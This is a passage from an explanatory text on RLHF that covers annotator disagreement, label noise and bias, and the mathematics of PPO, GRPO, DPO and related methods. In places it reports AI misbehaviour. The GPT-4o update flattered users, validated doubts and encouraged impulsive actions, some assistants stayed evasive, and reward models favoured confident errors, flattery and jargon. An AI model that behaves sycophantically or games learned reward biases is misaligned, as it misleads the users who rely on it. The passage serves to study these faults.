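The solution is p ≈ 0.75, so each annotator would be right about three-quarters of the time. Even a perfect reward model would match only about 75% of single labels on a test set.

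The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful for Anthropic's figure because it compares researchers with crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only about 66% of the time. Independence is doubtful too. If both groups favor long answers, they will agree on some wrong choices, and the accuracy inferred from their agreement rate will be too high.

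Independent mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%. Random errors also leave the better response ahead on average. If 90% of careful judges would prefer a response but a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, it still wins 70% of the time, and its lead in score under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85.

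Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in Anthropic's data before training two models. For the model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the model with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. The usual accuracy test barely detected the errors, as swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% of labels did far more damage on the closest pairs than on the clearest ones, which matters because real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

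### Error or taste

Agreement of about 63% could also arise without any mistakes. Suppose everyone chooses carefully, but three-quarters of people prefer bulleted lists and a quarter prefer paragraphs. Two people picked at random will agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now the minority labels correctly record what some people want. In a lecture for the RLHF Book, Lambert describes preferences as what we use when there is no right answer, and gives the example of which tone is kinder.

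*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this split. It used software to find recurring differences between paired responses, then estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of winning. In Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label, the most divisive feature by far was whether a response used paragraphs or lists. Paragraphs lowered a response's win rate by 48 percentage points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. A model trained on the pooled labels learns to write lists for everybody. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that pooling labels determines which of several acceptable views the model can learn.

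More votes on each pair won't remove this kind of disagreement, but they will measure it if the developer records the split and not only the winner. A developer can also estimate the feature's effect separately for each person. Movva and colleagues did this for paragraphs and lists alone, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, and their predictions of each person's other choices improved slightly.

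Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator looking for emotional support would choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, while one looking for practical help might choose the blunt reply. Asking narrower questions helps. When the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

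### Asking the same person twice

Showing an annotator the same pair twice can distinguish mistakes from taste. An annotator who makes random mistakes a quarter of the time will contradict themselves on about 37% of repeated pairs, whereas one who consistently prefers responses written in paragraphs will keep choosing them.

In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same. In 25, they judged that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. For example, one person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, a reasonable person could have focused on different things each time. One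 annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. This breakdown of the 44 cases applies only to inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people often have firmer views when they compare two concrete answers.

In a second dataset, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Their ratings may not be more accurate, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent even when wrong. Nobody has yet shown that this filtering produces a better reward model.

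After some comparisons, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain the choice. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had just turned down. They couldn't see the two responses side by side at that point, so the test partly measured memory, and it doesn't show that the original choices were random. But it is a reason to be careful with written justifications such as NVIDIA's. Such explanations can still be informative. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' explanations matched at least one difference that Movva and colleagues' software had found between the two responses, compared with 33% for features absent from the pair.

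### Monitoring and paying annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Developers therefore can't screen for consistency using these traits and have to check people's work.

The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works poorly for preferences. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on a typical pair, and the expert's choices follow the same split. An annotator who pays full attention will agree with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will agree 60% of the time. Detecting such a small difference takes many pairs. On three of the four datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues estimated that a reliable check would take 100 to 500 pairs per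 annotator, even under optimistic assumptions.

They recommend secretly repeating pairs instead. If attentive people reverse 5% of their choices, the careful annotator will match their earlier answers 95% of the time and the careless one 86%, a gap more than three times as large. The company doesn't need an expert and doesn't penalise anyone for unusual tastes. But repeats can't catch a consistent bias. Someone who always picks the longer response or consistently misunderstands the instructions will pass every time. Standards may also shift gradually over a project, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

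Liu and colleagues also compared a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. With more checks, both schemes get closer to what the company could achieve if it observed effort directly, but proportional pay does so faster. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 1,000 cuts the remaining shortfall about tenfold under proportional pay and about fourfold under the bonus. This is a theoretical result for annotators who either work attentively or click at random. Real annotators who are paid for consistency might find it easier to adopt a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

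### What annotators reward

Length was the first of these biases to attract much attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. Annotators may have good reasons to choose long answers, which often contain more information, but a model can learn to write longer answers without including more information.

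To look past length, Movva and colleagues held the difference in word count constant when they estimated the effects of other features. They studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the largest effects concern the behaviour that developers use preference data to shape:

- **Format.** Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points among users of the Arena leaderboard.
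- **Questions and hedging.** In Anthropic's data, giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question added 7 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question cost 14.
- **Refusal.** Refusing a request cost 31 points on Arena, where many of the losing responses had correctly turned down toxic requests. Anthropic's annotators leaned the other way, and complying with a violent or illegal request cost 14 points.
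- **Tone.** Flippant jokes helped on Arena and Reddit but hurt in Anthropic's data.

A developer who mixes these datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about jokes and refusals. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reports that the company's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and that an assistant trained on their labels could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation.

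The penalty for uncertainty can also favour confident errors. In one test by Bai and colleagues, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections than to a reply in which the writer admitted not knowing. People had written both answers, which may have contributed to the mistake, because the reward model was trained only on text written by models.

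In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's comparisons and found that matching the user's views was also among the best predictors of which response annotators chose. The data were observational, so the agreeable responses may also have been better in other ways.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a more controlled test. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each answer again without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models. The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version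 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, in over 50% for jargon and vagueness, and least often for lists.

People showed no clear preference for flattery, choosing it about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' result, because a person can dislike gushing praise for asking a question and still favour an answer that matches their opinion without flattering them.

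The training data partly explain the reward models' preferences. When only one response in a training pair used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Wang and colleagues report that the collection mixes labels from people and language models, so it isn't clear how much of the imbalance comes from people. The preference for jargon was also considerably stronger in the reward models than in the data, perhaps because technical terms often appear in answers that are good for other reasons.

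Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated the feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon, but it rose by about four or five percentage points for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far. Movva and colleagues instead relabelled up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which an unsafe answer had beaten a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. Relabelling requires the developer to overrule the people who voted, which is easier to justify for toxic requests than for style.

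### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28 because the model had become too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it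 isn't known how much they contributed.

The checks before release mostly missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. Users who reward agreement with a thumbs up will probably also reward it in a trial, so the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

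### Faults that any training method inherits

PPO, DPO and best-of-n all increase the probability of responses that resemble the winners in the data. If annotators favour lists, confident answers or agreement with the user, that preference becomes part of what all three methods optimise for. The same is true when annotators misread the instructions or outvote a minority with different tastes. Replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm won't separate the patterns the developer wanted from the others.

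If both responses in each pair have the same tone, no algorithm can learn from the labels which tone people prefer. How often paired responses differ in a given trait varies widely between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in arena data but only 20% in PRISM.

The training method can still affect how much damage a fault in the preference data does. The exaggerated preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured arose partly in the reward models, and a method that fits the same pairs differently might exaggerate less. How hard a developer optimises also matters. But faulty data can do harm without reinforcement learning. Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses, without updating the language model. When half the labels had been swapped, which leaves no information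 about quality, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew.

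## The optimisation methods, with and without reinforcement learning

A developer who has collected preference labels still has to decide how far to move the model towards the responses people chose. Most methods start from the same answer, the objective behind the penalised reward in the original RLHF pipeline:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses y generated by the policy π itself, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref. PPO, its simpler relatives and DPO are different ways to search for the policy that does best on this trade-off.

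### The policy that solves the objective

Suppose the panicking speaker's message has only three possible replies: a blunt one with reward 0, a plain one with reward 1 and a warm one with reward 2. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1. A policy that always wrote the warm reply would earn a reward of 2, but subtracting its KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, would leave 0.39. That is worse than not training, because the reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty.

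The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each reply's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all replies, and dividing each product by Z(x) gives probabilities that add up to 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
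|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Warm | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Here Z is 2.79, and the optimal policy scores log Z, or 1.03, after the penalty. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives the proof line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) and adding and subtracting log Z gives

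KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

The log Z term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the minimum is at π = π*.

The choice of β makes a large difference. At β = 10, the three probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to where they started. At β = 0.1, the warm reply gets more than 99.99%. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned the penalty for InstructGPT, values of 0 and 2 both gave poor human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to over-optimise. These settings don't transfer directly between projects, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

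The formula only rescales the probabilities that the reference model gives to replies. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, and a very rare reply needs a very large reward to become common.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real model, because Z sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^255 possible sequences of just 50 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids computing this sum by sampling responses, while DPO uses algebra to eliminate Z.

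### Sample, score, compare, update

The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for this job is REINFORCE, from 1992. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a response to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score it with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty to get the penalised reward R.
3. Subtract a baseline b, an estimate of what the policy usually earns. The difference, R − b, is the advantage.
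4. Move the parameters in the direction (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. The reward model only has to supply a number, so a person or a computer program could supply it instead.

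At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so there is no penalty. With the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the blunt, plain and warm replies have advantages of −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. Without a baseline, the blunt reply would produce no update, and the update raising the plain reply's probability would have a weight of 1 instead of 0.3. The updates would point in the same direction on average, but individual ones would be noisier.

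As the warm reply becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the optimum, the penalised reward is 2 − 0.97 for the warm reply, 1 + 0.03 for the plain reply and 0 + 1.03 for the blunt reply. All three equal 1.03, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the model. Real training never reaches the optimum exactly, because it uses only a small sample of responses and stops after a limited number of steps.

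### What PPO adds

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to take several update steps on each batch of samples instead of discarding it after one. But the samples come from the policy as it was before the first step, and repeated steps on them can push the policy much too far.

PPO limits this by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises

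min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when sampled and its advantage is positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but going further brings no more gain. For a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so later steps can still correct the mistake. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

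Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. So a policy could drift far from the reference model in small steps without triggering the clip.

PPO also adds a value model, or critic, which is used to give each token its own advantage. In RLHF the reward model scores only the finished response, so the score doesn't show which words contributed to it. The value model predicts the final penalised reward from any partial response. If its prediction rises from 0.7 to 1.5 after the policy writes "That sounds stressful", those words can get credit for the 0.8 increase. A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on these predictions. At λ = 0, each token's credit comes from the change in prediction at the next step. At λ = 1, it comes from the reward the response went on to receive, minus the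 prediction at that point. Lower values of λ make the estimates steadier but more affected by the value model's errors.

The value model is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. PPO can therefore need four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take 56 gigabytes, not counting gradients and optimiser state.

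### Removing the value model

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that language models don't have the erratic updates PPO was built to prevent. A robot's policy usually has them early on because it starts out random, but a language model that has been through SFT already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO's clip was active less than 5% of the time. They also pointed out that the reward is given for the whole response, so a developer can treat the response as one action and drop the predictions for partial text.

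That leaves REINFORCE and the choice of a baseline. A running average of all past rewards takes almost no computation, but it is the same for easy and hard prompts. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. If four replies to the panicking speaker earn 0, 1, 1 and 2, the last has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of +1.33. The first has an advantage of −1.33, and the middle two have zero. The extra samples replace the value model but require generating more text.

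Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the same idea with a different scale. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the four replies get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. For DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and took one update step per batch. Clipping has no effect in that setup because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the samples.

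Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences, which matters for style. Four replies with rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 get exactly the same GRPO advantages as four with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. RLOO would give the best reply in the first group an advantage of only +0.13. When several competent replies differ by less than the reward model's error, GRPO can therefore make a full-sized update based on noise.

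GRPO removes the value model but still needs a source of scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO at one point as needing no estimated reward model, but its step-by-step version of the method takes one as an input. A developer can leave out the reward model only when something else supplies the score, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer. DeepSeekMath used reward models, and in an iterative version its developers kept training the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% older data. They also reset the reference model to the current policy at each round. After a reset, the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

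GRPO soon spread beyond mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it in the general post-training of a large model and reports that it brought the model closer to human preferences.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the optimal policy and read it backwards. If a reward and a reference model determine the best policy, then a policy and a reference model also reveal the reward it would be best for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

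r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is still impossible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log[ π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ]

We can check this with the three replies. The warm reply's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.529, and log(0.529 / 0.2) is 0.97. The blunt reply's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.179, and log(0.179 / 0.5) is −1.03. The difference between the two logs is 2, which equals the gap between the replies' rewards, and we did not need Z to calculate it.

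The Bradley-Terry formula also needs only a difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put this expression into the loss that developers already used to train reward models, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

Here σ(d) is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of d. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward, and the gap between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Dropping β log Z(x) loses no information, because comparisons cannot reveal it, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* Whether minimising this loss gives the same policy as RLHF depends on further assumptions.

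DPO is a short procedure. For each preference pair, the developer computes the log-probability of each response under both the model being trained and the reference model, by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. These four values determine the margin, which determines the loss, and an ordinary gradient step lowers the loss. Because the reference model never changes, the developer can compute its log-probabilities once before training and save them, which Lambert says halves peak memory.

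Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−margin). At the start the trained and reference models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The responses in preference pairs often come from someone else's model. In that case, "Direct Preference Optimization" recommends first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, which brings the reference model closer to the text in the dataset.

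### Responses outside the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose annotators compare the warm reply with the blunt one and never see the plain one. Training could move the probabilities to 0.02 for the blunt reply, 0.10 for the warm one and 0.88 for the plain one. The warm reply's probability has halved, but the blunt reply's has fallen by a much larger factor, so the margin is 2.5. For a pair labelled in the warm reply's favour, the loss is lower than at the true optimum, where the margin is 2, even though the model now mostly writes the plain reply, which no annotator judged.

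Lambert calls this preference displacement and reports that DPO lowers the probability of both responses in practice, though nobody knows how much harm this does. Zeng and colleagues give a more extreme case in which the third reply has zero probability under the reference model. A policy can minimise the DPO loss and still produce that reply often, whereas the policy that optimises the shared objective never produces it.

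With PPO or RLOO, the policy would start to generate the plain reply during training, and the reward model would score it. The penalised reward would be low, so the next updates would bring the reply's probability back down. This correction depends on the reward model scoring the unfamiliar reply accurately.

### Best-of-n and training on the winners

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It samples n responses, scores them with a reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. With n = 4 and the reference model from the example, the user would get the blunt reply 6% of the time, the plain one 35% and the warm one 59%, which is close to the optimal policy at β = 1. With n = 16, the user would get the warm reply 97% of the time, so raising n has a similar effect to lowering β.

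Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so these percentages would be the same if the warm reply's reward were 200 instead of 2. But the model has to write n responses for every prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues considered impractical even for moderate n.

Fine-tuning on the best samples does that extra computation during training instead. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model selects one, and the developer trains the policy to imitate it with the usual SFT loss. Ahmadian and colleagues tested a version called reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). In a related method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer keeps every response that passes a check. The samples can all come from the SFT model, or the developer can draw new ones from the policy as it improves. RAFT does not train on the rejected responses, so if it selects one response from every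 four, it leaves three unused.

DeepSeekMath's developers put these methods into one formula. Each update adds up terms of the form ∇ log π(y | x), multiplied by a coefficient. The methods differ in who wrote the responses and how the coefficient is set:

- In SFT, people usually write the responses, and every coefficient is 1.
- In fine-tuning on the best samples, the model writes them. The winner's coefficient is 1 and the others' are 0.
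- In DPO, the chosen response has a positive coefficient and the rejected one a negative coefficient of the same size.
- In RLOO and GRPO, the coefficient is the advantage, which can be large or small and positive or negative.

Imitating the winning responses among fresh samples is the same as running REINFORCE with an advantage of 1 for winners and 0 for losers. If reinforcement learning is reported to beat imitation, the improvement may therefore come from using fresh samples or negative coefficients.

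### Changing the DPO loss

Many later methods keep DPO's fixed dataset and change its formula. One problem they address is that most pairs have only one label. If 88% of people prefer the warm reply and the data contain many labels for the pair, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a separately trained reward model provides some regularisation, and that DPO can lose this regularisation and drift towards always giving the same answer.

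Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = ( log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

The parameter τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.25 the target is 2, and the loss rises again if training overshoots it. The loss comes from an objective that replaces the reward with the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed model. That probability cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and so, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out, can outweigh the KL penalty.

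A fixed target can also stop training too early. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. In the example, the reference model writes the warm reply 0.4 times as often as the blunt one. With τ = 1 the target is 0.5, and reaching it multiplies this ratio by 1.65 to give 0.66, so the blunt reply is still more common.

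IPO also doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Zeng and colleagues show how that assumption can fail even when each person is consistent. In their example, three people rank three responses from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A method called Nash learning from human feedback handles such cycles by training a model that predicts the winner of any pair, then looking for a policy that no other policy can reliably beat. The search is harder because the opposing policy keeps changing along with the one being trained.

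*KTO* (2024), which introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, based its loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), training maximises one of two values, depending on the rating:

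thumbs up: λ_D · σ( β( log[π / π_ref] − z₀ ) )

thumbs down: λ_U · σ( β( z₀ − log[π / π_ref] ) )

The reference point z₀ reflects how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall. A well-rated response should gain more probability than this overall drift, and a badly rated one should gain less. The developer can set the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for an imbalance between good and bad ratings, for example when users leave ten thumbs up for every thumbs down.

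The value also flattens at both extremes, so a response whose rating strongly contradicts the model has little influence on training, whereas DPO gives such cases the most weight. KTO's approach is safer if the rating was a mistake, but it may ignore difficult examples that the model most needs to learn. Single ratings also depend on both the quality of the response and the difficulty of the prompt, so a user can give a thumbs down to the best answer any model could have written. A preference pair avoids this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

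### Doing without the reference model

SimPO, from *SimPO* (2024), replaces the implicit reward with the response's average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) log π(y_r | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Each additional token lowers the total log-probability, so using the total would favour shorter responses. For example, a 20-token response with a total of −30 scores higher than a 100-token response with a total of −120, but its average per token is lower (−1.5 against −1.2).

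The argument for SimPO's reward is that it reflects how likely the model is to write a reply. Under DPO, a warm reply whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 has a higher implicit reward than a blunt one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, yet the model still writes the blunt one more often. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO as making the ranking by reward match the ranking by probability, apart from the adjustment for length.

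A second argument for SimPO is that it uses less memory than DPO because it needs no reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that DPO's reference model doubles memory use, but a developer with a fixed dataset can avoid most of that increase by saving the reference log-probabilities in advance. SimPO also lacks the term that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so the developer has to rely on a low learning rate and a short training run to preserve the model's other abilities.

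*ORPO* (2024) merges preference training with SFT, so there is one training stage and one model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a term that compares the odds, p / (1 − p), of the two responses. The SFT term discourages the displacement that DPO allows, because the loss rises if the chosen response becomes less likely. It also trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including those chosen only because the alternative was worse.

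### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the original DPO loss but collects new preference pairs during training. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge marks the better one, and the developer takes a DPO step on the pair. The process then repeats with the updated policy. The judge can be a person, a language model or a reward model. The developer can collect new pairs at every step or in rounds of many thousands of pairs.

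If the policy in the earlier example started to favour the plain reply, that reply would soon appear in the new pairs and the judge would compare it with the warm one. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest online DPO when the policy's responses no longer resemble the dataset. But online DPO loses much of DPO's convenience, because the developer has to generate text during training and usually run a reward model too.

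### The methods side by side

The table counts whole models and leaves out gradients and optimiser states. For PPO, RLOO and GRPO, an automatic check can replace the reward model, which reduces the count by one. "Saved" means the developer has computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

| Method | Data needed | Separate reward model | Fresh samples | Reinforcement learning algorithm | Models in memory | Main cost |
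|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts | Yes | Continuously | Yes | 4 | Training a value model and tuning many settings |
| REINFORCE, RLOO | As for PPO | Yes | Continuously, several per prompt for RLOO | Yes | 3 | Generating responses |
| GRPO | As for PPO | Yes | Continuously, often dozens per prompt | Yes | 3 | Generating large groups of responses |
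| Best-of-n | Preference pairs for the reward model | Yes | Whenever someone uses the model | No | 2 | n responses for every answer |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples | As for PPO | Yes | Once or in rounds | No | 2 | Generating responses and discarding most of them |
| DPO | Preference pairs | No | No | No | 2, or 1 if saved | Pairs that no longer match the policy |
| IPO | Preference pairs | No | No | No | 2, or 1 if saved | As for DPO, plus choosing a target margin |
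| KTO | Single responses rated good or bad | No | No | No | 2, or 1 if saved | Less information in each label |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | No | No | 1 | No direct limit on drift |
| ORPO | Preference pairs with chosen responses worth imitating | No | No | No | 1 | No direct limit on drift |
| Online DPO | Prompts and a judge | Usually | Every step or in rounds | No | 3, or 2 if people judge | Generating and judging new pairs |

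## Theoretical arguments about whether reinforcement learning is needed

PPO and DPO start from the same objective, so in principle they could produce the same policy and differ only in the resources they need. Whether they do depends on how well each model can fit the data and on which responses people compared. The best-known argument for reinforcement learning is about whether to learn from feedback or by imitation, so it doesn't bear on the choice between PPO and DPO.

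### Imitation and invented answers

After ChatGPT's release, many developers wondered why they couldn't simply train a model on good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) considered several possible reasons. He gave little weight to the common objection that SFT penalises harmless differences in wording, because SFT works well in practice.

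He found an argument from learning theory more convincing. A learner given only examples depends on which ones the teacher picks. If every demonstration of a warm reply contains a bulleted list, a model may learn that warmth requires lists. A model that can submit its own attempts, such as a warm reply in paragraphs, will discover that lists are optional. This holds even if the teacher is careless or hostile, as long as the teacher judges the attempts honestly.

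Goldberg's main argument comes from a talk by John Schulman and is about factual questions. In Schulman's example, as The Decoder reported it, the SFT data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the film appeared in the pretraining data, the model learns to report a fact it has stored. If it didn't, the model may memorise this one answer, or it may learn to produce plausible film titles in general. So training on demonstrations that are all true can still teach a model to make things up. The people who write the demonstrations can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. If they write "I don't know" for difficult questions, the model may instead learn to withhold facts it has stored.

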